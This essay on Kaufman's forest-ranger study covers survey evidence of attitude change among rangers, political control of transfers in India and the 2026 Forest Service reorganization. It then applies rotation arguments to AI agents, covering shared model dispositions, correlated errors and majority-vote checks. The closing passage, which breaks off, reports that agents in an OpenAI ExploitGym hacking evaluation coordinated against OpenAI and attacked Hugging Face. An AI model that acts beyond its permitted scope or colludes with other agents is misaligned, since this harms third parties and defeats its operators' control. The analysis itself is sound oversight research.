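Tuchmann and his colleagues relied on the 1981 survey of 400 rangers and 57 supervisors and saw little possibility that dissent or diversity would develop inside the Service. Brown and Harris tested this in the summer of 1990 by repeating 13 of the 1981 questions. They drew 344 district rangers at random, picked 124 forest supervisors from the agency's roster, and got usable answers from 246 rangers (72 percent) and 70 supervisors (56 percent).

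Seven of the questions measured how favourably an officer viewed a goal or practice in the national forests, on a scale from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable), with 3 as the dividing line.

| Goal or practice | Rangers 1981 | Rangers 1990 | Supervisors 1981 | Supervisors 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More wood production | 2.35 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.99 |
| Herbicides on brush | 1.96 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 3.40 |
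| Pesticides against insects | 2.04 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 2.71 |
| More livestock forage | 2.23 | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.01 |
| Energy and mineral development | 2.08 | 2.84 | 1.96 | 2.74 |
| Development for recreation | 2.13 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.60 |
| Users pay for non-market services | 2.38 | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.26 |

Among rangers, views on every item except user payments changed by a statistically significant amount. Views on wood production changed most, from mild support to clear opposition. Brown and Harris call this a 66 percent change, which overstates it a little, because they divide the shift by the 1981 score, and the result depends on the scale starting at 1. The shift of 1.56 points is 39 percent of the scale's full range. Their text also has two small errors. It gives the rangers' 1981 score on recreation as 2.23 and the change on livestock as 33 percent, but their table has 2.13 and 37 percent,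 which match the arithmetic.

Rangers who didn't reply are unlikely to explain the result. Even if they had all held the average view of 1981, the 1990 score on wood would have been about 3.47, still on the unfavourable side.

The question's wording may explain part of the change. The question was about *increased* production, and Brown and Harris note that harvests in the 1980s were at or near record levels. A ranger who always thought the same harvest level was about right might have welcomed an increase in 1981 and opposed one in 1990 without changing his values.

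The other six questions are less open to this objection. Brown and Harris took them from a national opinion poll, and each asked officers to choose between two directions for the country on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Rangers moved from 4.70 to 2.57 on whether protecting the environment mattered more than economic growth, which put them on the environment's side. They moved from 5.61 to only about neutral, 4.14, on whether to preserve nature for its own sake or use it to produce goods. The average ranger of 1990 therefore favored production less than before but had not become a preservationist.

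Brown and Harris found no statistically significant difference between rangers and supervisors on any question in either year, and took this as a sign that the two ranks thought alike. But with only 57 and 70 supervisors in the two years, the comparison could easily have missed a gap of a quarter of a point. Matching averages can also hide disagreement. A score of 3.06 on livestock could mean that nearly every ranger was neutral, or that half were strongly for more grazing and half strongly against. Stronger evidence is that both ranks moved in the same direction, and by similar amounts, on nearly every question.

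Rangers in 1990 had served an average of 20.5 years, so the typical ranger had joined around 1970. When the first survey went out, he had been in the agency for over a decade, long enough for the Service to shape him.

Either these officers had changed their minds, or people with different views had replaced the rangers of 1981. Replacement is possible because the 1981 rangers had joined around 1962 on average, before most of the environmental laws. But it can explain only so much. Suppose that a third of the 1990 rangers had already been rangers in 1981 and still had the old average opinion on wood. The other two thirds would then have had to average 4.69 on a scale with a maximum of 5. If unchanged veterans had made up more than about 41 percent, the others would have had to average above 5. Both probably happened, though nobody has traced individual rangers from one survey to the other.

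Both explanations are a problem for Twight and his colleagues. Rangers may have changed their minds after ten or twenty years in the Service, which would mean that its training and transfers had not fixed their outlook. Or people with new opinions may have risen to be rangers, in which case promotion from within had not kept them out. Most rangers and supervisors were still professional foresters, so the change cannot have come only from the biologists and other specialists the Service had recently hired.

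The result does less damage to Kaufman's warning. Public criticism of the Service had been growing since the 1960s, so officers who had changed their minds by 1990 had been slow to do so. The result also suggests that officers can stay fairly united while their shared opinion changes. Rangers and supervisors agreed in 1981 that the forests should produce more wood, and in 1990 they agreed that the forests should not. The methods Kaufman described may have helped to keep their views aligned, but exposure to the same newspapers and court cases could also have done so.

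### Dissent from inside

In 1989 employees founded the Association of Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics to press for reform. Tuchmann and his colleagues called it a bit of glasnost, after the opening-up of the Soviet Union. They thought it was limited to staff and that the line officers stood firm, and predicted that "glasnost should give way to Tien An Men Square", where the Chinese government had crushed protests that June.

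They were wrong about at least the line officers' opinions. Supervisors in the northern Rockies and the Pacific Northwest wrote letters of complaint to the chief. The northern Rockies supervisors warned that, without major changes, the agency's mission statement, "Caring for the land and serving people", would "never move from rhetoric to reality". Brown and Harris said that they could not confirm or predict a crackdown from their survey, but it did show that the new attitudes had reached the chain of command.

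The agency's rewards had not caught up with its employees' values. In the 1989 survey for the supervisors' conference in Tucson, employees said the Service should most reward professional competence, care for healthy ecosystems and concern for future generations, but they ranked these among the values it rewarded least. They thought it rewarded loyalty to the Service, meeting targets and promoting its image. An ambitious officer who thought the harvest was too high therefore had good reason to meet his timber target and say nothing.

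Some of the pressure for timber came from Congress. In the northern Rockies, the Service's professionals estimated that the forests could sustain only a much smaller harvest than the targets Congress had set. On funding, Brown and Harris quote a 1990 study by V. Sample, which found that Congress was "apparently unswayed" by the agency's plans to shift its emphasis away from timber, grazing and minerals. Rangers had come to doubt the targets, but loyalty to the agency gave them a reason to keep meeting them.

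David Iverson, an economist in the Service's regional office in Utah and a founding board member of the employees' association, thought the agency's good reputation had been part of the problem. In *Kaufman's Paradox*, a comment on Fleischman's critique of Kaufman, Iverson (2017) wrote that praise from academics had left employees "unaware that they might be captured" by the interests they thought they had kept out. He meant capture of the agency as a whole, so a ranger who faithfully carried out a policy that favoured loggers could not tell from his own conduct that anything was wrong. Iverson conceded that the officers' professionalism partly protected them from corrupting influences, but he thought it also made them rigid when they had to weigh conflicting duties.

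Iverson also recalled that the Service invited Kaufman in the early 1990s to give an update on his book, and that Kaufman used the talk, "The Paradox of Excellence", to repeat his warning. The better the organization became at "mental manipulation", he told them, "the more uncertain its future became". According to Iverson, the Service then buried the talk. His evidence is that he could find only one mention of it online besides his own, and that the Forest Service page holding the text had disappeared. This evidence is thin, because agencies often lose old web pages. Iverson was also disappointed with the Service, and told The Herald Times, in *Forest Service morale sinks to a new low*, that he had left an agency that was "demoralized and cowering in the shadows". Still, the warning was Kaufman's own, and he had been making it since 1960.

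### Scattered bias and shared bias

Transfers correct local biases much better than errors that all rangers share. For example, ten districts might each be able to supply 10 million board feet of timber a year without decline. In one case, five rangers have grown close to local mill owners and sell 12 million each, while the other five have grown close to local campers and sell 8 million each. In another, all ten rangers learned the same over-optimistic figure for tree growth and sell 12 million each.

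Scattered errors are easier to notice than a shared one. An inspector who compares districts will ask why one sells 50 percent more timber than another, and a ranger who moves from an 8-million district to a 12-million one will be startled by what his predecessor was doing. When every ranger makes the same error, the inspector sees ten matching reports, and each new ranger finds that his predecessor did what he would have done. Detecting the error then requires comparing the harvest with something other than another district, such as measurements of the trees. A citizen who appeals a sale will also have a harder time, because the official who hears the appeal probably learned the same growth figure.

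The scattered errors matter even though the ten districts together sell 100 million board feet, which is the right total. Five forests are losing timber faster than it grows, and the uncut timber in the other five doesn't help them.

Local influence won't always push rangers in different directions, either. Ranchers in most districts want more grass, so if they won over many rangers separately, the rangers' errors would mostly be similar. Comparing districts would then reveal little, and headquarters would see a national pattern with no single cause. Transfers might still help if the rangers' sympathies came from particular neighbours and faded when the rangers left.

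A shared error is in one respect easier to correct than scattered ones, because it may need only one correction. If headquarters changes the growth figure, ten obedient rangers will sell 10 million the next year, following the new figure as loyally as they followed the old one. Scattered errors need many separate corrections, each of which may anger somebody local, although the supervisor at least knows the right answer and has the authority to insist on it.

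This only works if the agency's leaders accept that there is a mistake, and in an agency that promotes from within, they learned the same figure when they were rangers. Rangers must also be more loyal to the agency's decisions than to its old beliefs, and the three policies that Kaufman's rangers blocked show that they sometimes were not. For both reasons, outsiders often have to correct a shared bias.

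That seems to be roughly what happened to the Forest Service. Mohai introduced a set of studies that looked beyond attitudes to budgets, timber sales, recreation, wildlife, staffing, lawsuits and acts of Congress. He thought they left little doubt that the agency had changed substantially over two decades. He said two of the contributors, Jones and Taylor, made a rather strong case that the courts and the appeals process had been important catalysts. Jones and Callaway made a similar case for Congress. These studies track trends, so they can't show how much would have changed without the lawsuits. Mohai also mentions the belief that pressure came from inside, as the Service hired more women, minorities and people trained outside forestry.

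In *Evolution of the Forest Service*, Sample describes a 1991 ruling in which a federal judge in Washington State made clear that the duty to protect habitat came first where it conflicted with the Service's traditional multiple-use management. The Service had long started from the timber targets set by Congress and fitted wildlife around them. Transferring rangers could not have reversed those priorities, because every replacement would have worked to the same targets.

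Outside correction can also misdirect a sound agency, and a loyal corps offers little protection against that. In June 2026 E&E News' *Political hires break with tradition at the Forest Service* described a dispute over who should choose the agency's leaders. Defenders of the older arrangement valued a chief who stayed on from one administration to the next, because this helped the Service resist political pressure. The Trump administration and its supporters held that a president sets policy and should be able to install a team at every level to carry it out. The more reliably rangers follow headquarters, the more the outcome of that dispute affects what they do.

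## When transfers do not build loyalty

Whoever chooses the Service's chief gains influence over a corps that follows headquarters, but whoever chooses an officer's next post influences that officer directly. Kaufman's argument that transfers build loyalty assumes that the agency chooses the post, that the post is worth having, and that the officer's family can follow him there. These conditions roughly held in the Forest Service in the 1950s. Where they don't hold, an agency can move its officers constantly and still find that they leave or become loyal to somebody else.

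### A similar structure with poorer results

Fleischman argues that Kaufman left out politics, and he cites today's Forest Service and India's forest departments as evidence. He says both have structures similar to the one Kaufman described but get poorer outcomes. If structure and training were enough to produce compliance, they should have produced it in these cases too.

Fleischman attributes the difference to political coalitions, loosely coordinated groups that share goals for an agency and can include legislators, interest groups and local people. He argues that coalitions influence how officials carry out a policy, and so get results they could not have got by changing the law or the organization chart. In his account, the features of the setting that matter most are how far the public agrees on what the agency is for and how much corruption there is. On this view, rangers in the 1950s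 complied partly because few powerful people wanted them to do anything else.

If Kaufman's explanation is complete, a government could repair a weak agency by copying the Service's recruitment, manual, inspections and transfers. Fleischman's account implies that this would fail unless the reformers also won allies in the places where the officials work.

Fleischman had begun his Indian research by borrowing Kaufman's method. In 2010 he moved to Vidarbha, in eastern Maharashtra, to interview forest officers and watch them work. Kaufman reported spending a week in each location. In a 2010 draft, *Administrative Behavior in Forest Governance Reform in India*, Fleischman said he planned to stay longer, hoping to avoid Kaufman's "major oversights", chiefly the failure to notice that the U.S. Forest Service was "largely a political captive of the timber industry". He based that charge on two books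 from the 1980s.

The draft compares how one department carried out several policies. Officers made many of the changes that India's Supreme Court had ordered in the Godavarman case, a long lawsuit over forest protection. They did much less with Joint Forest Management, a programme for sharing the care of forests with villagers, or with the Forest Rights Act of 2006, which lets people claim rights in the forests. Fleischman argues that the successful policies gave powerful and competent people something they wanted, while nobody with local power pressed for the other two.

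The department had the same structure in each case, so structure alone cannot explain why some policies succeeded and others did not. But the policies also differed in difficulty. Whatever the local politics, a department can probably obey a court more easily than it can give villagers part of its authority. Fleischman called his conclusions tentative.

In his published work, he argues that politics caused both the poorer outcomes and the structural differences between these agencies and the one Kaufman studied. But if politics changed the structure, the changed structure may have caused the poorer outcomes, and two cases can't separate these possibilities. India also differs from the Forest Service of the 1950s in who orders the transfers, which bears directly on loyalty.

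### Who chooses an Indian official's next post

In the 1950s, forest supervisors and regional foresters, most of whom had been rangers themselves, decided a ranger's next post. In India, elected politicians often decide where civil servants are posted. Officers of the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service, have career-long jobs, and the constitution limits how politicians can reward or punish them. In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2007) found that a state's chief minister, the head of its elected government, asserts control over these officers on taking office by reassigning them. In the final version of the paper, they report that politicians control officers through frequent transfers between posts of varying importance, and that highly skilled officers face fewer political transfers than others.

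Transfers give politicians this power because officials care where they live. ThePrint describes research by Devesh Kapur, Aditya Dasgupta and Anustubh Agnihotri, who found that civil servants of many ranks and services strongly prefer particular places, mostly near their home towns and with urban amenities, and would give up some income to be posted there. A politician who controls postings can therefore offer a good one or threaten a bad one while losing almost nothing himself.

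Suppose a forest officer finds a contractor felling more trees than his licence allows, and the contractor is a friend of a legislator who can influence transfers. If the officer prosecutes, he may be sent to a remote post within a month, just after his children have settled in a good school, so he lets the matter drop and isn't transferred. The number of transfers therefore understates how much control legislators gain from the threat of them, since officers who yield stay where they are.

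In Kaufman's account, a transfer takes the officer away from people who want him to bend the rules. In this system, those people can threaten him with a transfer to make him bend the rules, even in his first week, before he has made a friend in the district. Longer service teaches him that his family's comfort depends on politicians, not that the department is the one constant in his life. Since politicians lose elections, he may do best to stay on good terms with several of them.

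Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) found strong evidence that some politicians profit from their power over transfers, although the study concerns investment and not forests. After India opened more of its economy to foreign investors in 2005, officials in the affected districts had more approvals to sell. Those susceptible to political pressure became more likely to receive transfers and posts where bribes were plentiful. In close elections, where winners and losers should be much alike, only winners with influence over transfers grew abnormally rich.

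Some officials ask politicians to arrange their transfers, and those who get a posting this way owe a favour in return. OrissaPOST reported that the personnel department of India's central government had objected to the growing number of transfer requests that junior officers sent through ministers and members of parliament.

The same newspaper reported unrest among Indian Forest Service officers over transfers that followed findings of illegal activity in the Corbett Tiger Reserve. The officers said that the transfers broke a 2013 Supreme Court order guaranteeing them a minimum term in each post. The government may have had good grounds for the transfers. But short stays supposedly made Kaufman's rangers more independent, while these officers wanted longer ones as protection. A guaranteed term weakens a politician's threat to transfer an officer, because he has to wait to carry it out.

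None of these researchers measured how loyal Indian officers felt to their departments. They studied officers' incentives, which discourage such loyalty. *Environmental Management in India* (1999), a study of the Indian Forest Service, likewise lists political manipulation among the main challenges officers had faced over the previous twenty years. An officer might still be devoted to forestry and resist political pressure, and the finding that skilled officers face fewer political transfers suggests that some can do so with less risk of being moved.

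### Kaufman's reply

Kaufman answered Fleischman with a one-page commentary, apologizing that the message of his book had not come through. To show that he had noticed politics, he recalled how Gifford Pinchot had manoeuvred to put the Service in the Department of Agriculture. The Department of the Interior already had charge of the federal lands, but the logging and lumber industries had much more influence there and in the congressional committees that oversaw it.

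This example arguably supports Fleischman's argument more than Kaufman's. If Pinchot's manoeuvre protected the Service from the lumber companies, it also protected the men who decided rangers' transfers. A mill owner who wanted a strict ranger moved had to persuade a regional forester. In a less protected department, he might have gone to a politician, as the contractor's friend does in the Indian example.

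Kaufman's reply addresses the charge that he ignored politics altogether, but it doesn't explain why similar structures should work badly in India or in the present Forest Service. He had shown what the Service's leaders could do with transfers while they controlled them. He could not have seen what happens without that control in the five districts he visited.

### The Service after the 1950s

Politicians did not gain control over transfers in the same way in the United States, but the ranger's job and household changed. In 1981 Leman went back to Kaufman's five districts while working at Resources for the Future, the institute for which Kaufman had written the book. He found different rangers there. With a new ranger every two and a half years, each post would have changed hands about nine times since Kaufman's visits. Because Leman returned to the same places, differences between forests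 could not be mistaken for changes over time.

Tipple and Wellman's subtitle describes thirty years of change in the Forest Service as a shift "from simplicity and homogeneity to complexity and diversity". In Kaufman's day, the Service stressed efficiency and economy. By 1991 it also had to be representative and responsive, meaning its decisions should reflect the range of people with a stake in the forests and address their concerns.

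This increases the disadvantages of short stays. A forester can use much the same skills to lay out a timber sale in Idaho as in Utah, but what he has learned about the people who come to his public meetings is of little use after he moves. The laws that opened up the Service also gave outsiders ways to challenge a ranger who favoured his neighbours. The agency therefore had somewhat less need of transfers to prevent capture, just as the disadvantages of transfers were growing.

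### When both partners had careers

The system of the 1950s also relied on wives who were free to move. Once a ranger's spouse had a career, each transfer could cost the family an income. One former employee, commenting on *USFS and Small, Forest-Based Communities*, a post on the forest policy blog The Smokey Wire, recalled that in the 1980s a spouse could find no work within commuting distance of Lakeview, Oregon. The couple moved to Sacramento and eventually found their best opportunities in Washington, D.C. Their moves took them to cities with work for both of them, away from the kind of place where rangers are needed.

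The expectation to move survived as an incentive. The same commenter mentions a "move to move up" culture and supposes that the Service meant it to keep long-serving staff from becoming more loyal to the community than to the agency. The career of Jacqueline Buchanan, whom the Agriculture Department named chief of the Service in December 2026, shows that moving could still lead to the top. According to UPR's *Amid reorganization, the U.S. Forest Service has a new chief* (2026), she had supervised national forests in New Mexico and Wyoming, been deputy head of the Rocky Mountain region, and then led the regions covering the Pacific coast and Alaska.

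Many employees lived outside the communities where they worked and drove in. For a 2021 study in the *Journal of Forestry*, discussed on The Smokey Wire, researchers interviewed 158 residents and agency staff in and around ten small forest communities in Washington, Oregon and California. Interviewees attributed turnover and long commutes to social isolation, better roads, and a lack of housing, jobs for spouses and services for children. They also mentioned the agency's incentives and culture, and declining social cohesion among its staff.

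Commuting weakens the argument that the Service was the constant in a ranger's life. If a ranger today drives two hours home to a city where her husband works and her children go to school, she may change districts twice without moving, and the city is the constant in her life. A commuter is also less likely to make friends among the ranchers, so she may be hard for them to capture even if she isn't especially attached to the agency.

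One resident who commented on the post wrote that the district ranger began commuting from a city hours away and "became invisible", and that hardly anybody outside the Service now knows who holds the job. The comments are anecdotes from people with an interest in the subject, but the interviews support their main point.

### What short stays cost the people who remain

Most of the residents in the *Journal of Forestry* study were dissatisfied with how little the Service engaged with their communities. Interviewees blamed the loss of staff first, then turnover and commuting. Agency employees viewed the change in the relationship less negatively than residents did. These are opinions about causes, and budget cuts had affected all ten communities, so the study can't show how much it would have helped if the remaining staff had stayed longer.

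IFMAT, the team that periodically assesses the management of American Indian tribes' forests, describes the harm more exactly in its fourth report, from the 2020s. Tribes often work with neighbouring national forests on restoration projects that last years or even decades. The district ranger usually serves as the line officer on large projects, but rangers often change posts to gain promotion and higher pay grades. This leaves the tribe as the only lasting partner, and its staff have to train each new ranger. IFMAT reports delays, strained relationships and burnout among tribal employees, who were already few.

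If a restoration project lasts 15 years and each new ranger takes six months to learn it, changing rangers every two and a half years gives the project six rangers and leaves it with one who is still learning for three years, or 20 percent of its life. With five-year terms, that would fall to a year and a half. The real loss could be larger, because a newcomer may reopen decisions that his predecessor had settled with the tribe.

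The federal government has a legal duty to tribes, known as the trust responsibility, so a ranger who takes a tribe's interests seriously is largely following policy. This eases the concern that a ranger who stays longer may grow more sympathetic to the tribe and put its interests ahead of the agency's. IFMAT wants the Service to include tribal partnerships in line officers' performance reviews. It also asks agencies to keep the same leaders for the length of a large project or, if they can't, to allow a proper handover.

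IFMAT found the most successful joint projects where agencies had appointed tribal liaisons and made real use of them, especially liaisons who had served for a long time or came from tribal communities. This suggests that an agency could keep a liaison who knows the local people in place while transferring the officers who make decisions. A commenter on The Smokey Wire had heard a similar idea inside the Service, to leave one generalist in each community for the long term, but noted that such a person might become loyal to the community instead of the agency. The risk would be smaller for an adviser than for a ranger, because the adviser can't sign a grazing permit. Some risk would remain, because a new ranger has to believe what the adviser tells him.

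### Moving a person and moving an office

Rangers in Kaufman's day knew when they joined that they would have to move, and those willing to do so might be promoted. By contrast, when an agency relocates a whole office, the staff may have taken their jobs because of the location, and those who move with the office usually do the same work as before.

In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved two of its Washington offices to Kansas City: the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. It announced the move in August 2018, chose the city in June 2019, and made the move effective at the end of that September. Casebolt collected the results in *What gets lost in the move*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit concerned with the federal workforce.

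| | Economic Research Service | National Institute of Food and Agriculture |
|---|---|---|
| Average permanent staff, 2017–18 | 298 | 303 |
| Lowest number of staff | 144 (January 2020) | 97 (September 2019) |
| Staff with two years' service or less, 2018 | 16.1% | 18.1% |
| Staff with two years' service or less, 2021 | 66.3% | 79.3% |
| Engagement score out of 100, 2018 | 66.6 | 44.5 |
| Engagement score out of 100, 2019 | 36.5 | 20.3 |

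Most of the affected employees left instead of moving to Missouri. In September 2018 the staff of the two offices had served about 17 years on average, but by September 2021 the average was only about eight to ten years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the research office published about half its usual number of reports. The grants office took 30 days longer than the year before to process a typical competitive grant, and had to replace seven of its eight budget staff within about six months.

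The engagement score measures commitment, satisfaction and willingness to put in extra effort, so it is the closest measure of loyalty here. It fell by 30 points in one office and 24 in the other, compared with 2.5 across the department. Some 2019 respondents were probably about to resign. The scores of those who stayed may have recovered later, but the pandemic and changes in the surveys make it impossible to tell.

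Resignations can raise the average loyalty of a rotating corps if the less committed leave early. The Kansas City move probably lowered it. Average length of service fell, so the offices lost many of their veterans, and Hall and his colleagues had found that Forest Service employees with longer service identified more strongly with the agency. If the same held in these offices, the move drove out many of the most loyal people, though some of them may have been close to retirement anyway.

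The first Trump administration also moved the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters to Grand Junction, Colorado, in 2019. WyoFile, citing High Country News, reports that less than 13 percent of the 328 affected employees agreed to relocate and only three went to Grand Junction. The Biden administration moved the headquarters back to Washington two years later.

### The reorganization announced in 2026

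On 31 March 2026 the Agriculture Department announced a similar plan for the Forest Service. It would move the headquarters from Washington to Salt Lake City and replace the nine regional offices with 15 state directors, some covering more than one state. Service centres would take over much of the regions' technical and administrative work. Barker reported in *Forest Service organizational shake-up designed to get more money and work* that the national forests and ranger districts would stay largely as they were. The plan would therefore change whom rangers' supervisors answer to, but it was not a plan to rotate rangers.

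Estimates of how many people would have to move vary widely. Barker reported in the spring that about 260 employees would move from Washington to Salt Lake City by the summer of 2027. At the end of June the chief, Tom Schultz, told WyoFile that fewer than 50 might have to leave the Washington area and fewer than 300 might have to move in the whole agency. Whistleblowers inside the Service put the figure as high as 1,900. Casebolt cites union polls in which three quarters of the employees likely to be affected expected to leave federal service instead of moving. The unions oppose the plan, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters, but the Kansas City move makes the poll result believable.

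In September a group of unions, non-profits and local governments sued. On 13 October Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, ordered the department to stop closing offices and reassigning employees beyond commuting distance. According to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks federal plan to relocate US Forest Service to Utah*, the order was to last until 11 December, when the government's current funding would run out. Chhabria's main reason was that the department had "almost certainly" broken funding restrictions that limit its power to reorganize without Congress's approval. KPCW's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from moving Forest Service headquarters to Utah* (2026) explains that the exact number of relocations did not matter, because the rule covers any change affecting more than ten staff and the department itself expected to move about 250.

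The government appealed, and its lawyers asked Chhabria to lift the order. KSAT's *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization* (2026) reports that the secretary, Brooke Rollins, said nine days after the ruling that she believed in the plan more than ever. AGDAILY's *USDA presses judge to lift the stay blocking 2,600 relocations* reports that Schultz supported the request by telling the court that the order, which was meant to prevent forced relocations, was also hindering the 2,500 voluntary reassignments the Service makes each year, and that 25 fire management posts were vacant. Schultz had an interest in making the order look harmful. Still, 2,500 moves a year in an agency of about 30,000 people is roughly one for every twelve employees, so transfers remain an ordinary part of the Service's work.

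Schultz unexpectedly stepped down on 3 December, and Buchanan took over at once. The appeal was still pending, and the order still blocked the reorganization.

### Closer to whom?

Schultz said the aim was to "bring the Forest Service closer to the people that we serve" and to give more power to district rangers and others in the field. There is a good case for this. Jim Caswell, a former supervisor of Idaho's Clearwater forest and former director of the Bureau of Land Management, told Barker that the plan would move decisions closer to the land. He also thought organizing by state made sense in Idaho, whose forests are split between regional offices in Montana and Utah. He supported the plan on the assumption that the directors would come from within the Service.

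The risk of capture lies mainly with the new directors, since rangers would be no closer to ranchers than before. Each director would have a staff of six to eight, including specialists in communications, legislative affairs and tribal affairs, and would spend much of the time dealing with state governments. Wyoming's office would be in Cheyenne, the state capital, so the official above the rangers' supervisors would be much closer to the governor.

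Retired officials disagree with the Service about what would follow. Bill Avey, who chairs the National Association of Forest Service Retirees, fears that state politics would govern forests that belong to the whole country. He points to the Bureau of Land Management, where he says state directors hold "very political positions". Steve Ellis, his predecessor, worked for both agencies and said that western governors of both parties had always preferred the Bureau's model. Chris Iverson, a retired Service leader, told KSAT that governors could use the state offices to press for the timber, oil, gas and grazing industries. Schultz replied to such worries that the Service's state directors would hold career posts, not political appointments.

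Career status protects a director less than it seems to, since Indian officials have it too. Paul Culhane's finding that officials resist pressure better when they face competing groups matters more. A regional forester deals with several governors, who may not all be angry at once, while a director responsible for a single state has only one to satisfy. Governors also answer to hikers and hunters, not just loggers, and a Democrat from Hawaii joined Utah's Republican governor in endorsing the plan for the Western Governors' Association. The pressure would not always favour industry, but it would more often come from one side at a time.

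If the Service told its directors to align their work with state priorities, a director who went along with the governor would be following orders, as the early grazing officials were when they followed their advisory boards. Rotating the directors would then change little.

Rotation could help if the instructions stayed national and the danger was that directors would begin to side with their states. Whether it did would depend on who could have a director moved. If a governor's complaint to the Secretary of Agriculture were enough, a strict director would be in much the same position as the Indian forest officer who found the contractor's extra stumps. A fixed term of four or five years would give him some protection, but it would sometimes keep a poor director in place too long.

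## What rotation does to the loyalties of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a language model like those behind chatbots, carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. Its operator can replace it in seconds, without the objections from governors or spouses that a ranger's transfer may meet. Replacing an agent costs far less than transferring a ranger, but it changes different things, and Kaufman's reason for expecting loyalty mostly doesn't apply.

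### What a replacement changes

Suppose a land agency uses 200 AI agents, one for each district, to manage its grazing permits. Each agent is an instance, a running copy of a model with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. Over a year, one district's instance reads hundreds of messages from ranchers. With so many of the ranchers' reasons in its record, it starts to grant requests it would have refused in its first week.

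A model's weights are set in training and, in an ordinary deployment, don't change while an instance runs. Anything the instance picks up in its post is therefore only in its record or in files it has written, and an operator can remove all of it by deleting them. A ranger who transferred, however, took his memories, and perhaps his sympathy for ranching, to the next district.

When an operator replaces an agent instance, the new instance still runs on the same model and follows the same general instructions. These are part of the deploying system, which consists of the model and any instructions, memory and tools that the operator's agents share. Shared dispositions are the tendencies that every agent of a deploying system brings to any post, mainly because they all run on the same trained model. An operator can replace an instance in three ways.

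| Replacement | What the successor lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, empty memory | Everything the old instance picked up | The model, the common instructions |
| Same model, inherited notes | Whatever the old instance left out of its notes | The model, the common instructions, the old instance's conclusions |
| Different model | The old record and the old model's training | The common instructions, and any errors that the two models share |

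A successor with an empty memory doesn't lean towards the ranchers, but it also doesn't know which springs dry up in August. It will read the same kind of messages from the same ranchers and, since it is the same model, will probably give in to them at about the same point. If that takes 300 messages, the operator could replace each instance after 100.

Notes passed from one AI instance to the next preserve local knowledge, along with any mistakes in it. If the old instance wrote that a certain family always keeps to its herd limit, its successor may not check, much as a new ranger relied on the staff who had worked for his predecessors. A second forester might have doubted the remark, but another instance of the same model would probably have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence.

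A different model brings different dispositions only if models really differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across companies and designs, so an operator who swaps one leading model for another may gain less than expected.

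Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people's mistakes cluster on it too. The measure also leaves out every question the second model gets right, and those are the questions where switching models helps.

AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts lowers the average squared error by only about 15 percent, compared with 53 percent for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2. Neither study tested whether models favour the people they deal with, so shared sympathies are an inference from shared mistakes.

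### The rangers' argument applied to agents

Kaufman's observation that the Service was the one constant in a ranger's life gives this argument when one applies it to AI agents:

1. An agent can pick up a bias in its post.
2. Replacing the agent removes that bias.
3. The deploying system stays the same from one instance to the next.
4. Agents become attached to what stays the same.
5. Regular replacement therefore makes agents loyal to the deploying system.

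An agent can pick up a bias, since everything in its record affects what it does next. Replacing the agent removes the bias if the successor starts with an empty memory, but may not if the successor inherits its notes. The system that deploys the agents also stays the same across replacements, more strictly than the Forest Service did across ranger transfers.

The argument does not hold for attachment. A ranger could grow attached to the Service because he remembered finding it in every town he had lived in. A fresh instance has had no earlier post, so it has not seen anything stay the same from one post to the next. An instance with inherited notes could read that twelve earlier instances had worked for the same operator, but it is hard to see why that would make it favour the operator.

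Transfers may have helped create the rangers' loyalty, but AI agents have their shared dispositions before their first post, and rotation only reveals them by removing what each instance picked up locally. This is an inference from how the systems work. Testing it would be much easier than choosing rangers for transfer by lottery, because an operator can copy an instance, replace one copy and leave the other in post.

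Experience in a post can still reach the model if the operator trains it further on records of agents' work. Every later instance then starts with what was learned, including instances in districts where nothing similar happened. Such training resembles a ranger's career more closely than rotation does.

### Two hundred agents

If each of the 200 permit agents independently has a 5 percent chance of developing a bias towards its ranchers, 10 agents will be biased on average. The number will usually fall between 4 and 16, and the chance that no agent is biased is about 1 in 28,500.

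If the agents instead pick up nothing locally, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model they share is biased, the average is again 10 biased agents. But the operator has a 95 percent chance of having none and a 5 percent chance of having all 200. If the model is biased, replacing every agent with a fresh copy would still leave him with 200 biased agents, just as new rangers could not correct a growth figure that the whole Service had learned.

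The difference also matters for safeguards that rely on a second opinion. If three agents decide each case by majority vote and each is independently biased in 5 percent of cases, the majority is biased in only 0.7 percent. The figure stays at 5 percent when the agents share one model, because they are all biased in the same cases.

Using two models for 100 agents each would reduce the chance that every agent is biased. If each model has an independent 5 percent chance of bias, the average is still 10 biased agents, but all 200 are biased only 0.25 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single model. The benefit is much smaller if the models are similar. If the second model is biased in half the cases where the first one is, all 200 agents are biased 2.5 percent of the time.

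A shared disposition may also appear only in certain posts. Suppose the model gives in to ranchers only when they mention a drought, and 10 of the 200 districts are having one. The operator sees 10 biased agents in scattered districts, as he would if they had drifted separately. He can find out which happened by putting fresh instances of the same model into those ten posts and waiting. If the old agents drifted by chance, each new one has about a 1 in 20 chance of drifting, so probably none or one of them will. If drought triggers a disposition in the model, all ten will.

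### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, many agents acted together against the wishes of OpenAI, which was running them to measure its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a code, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

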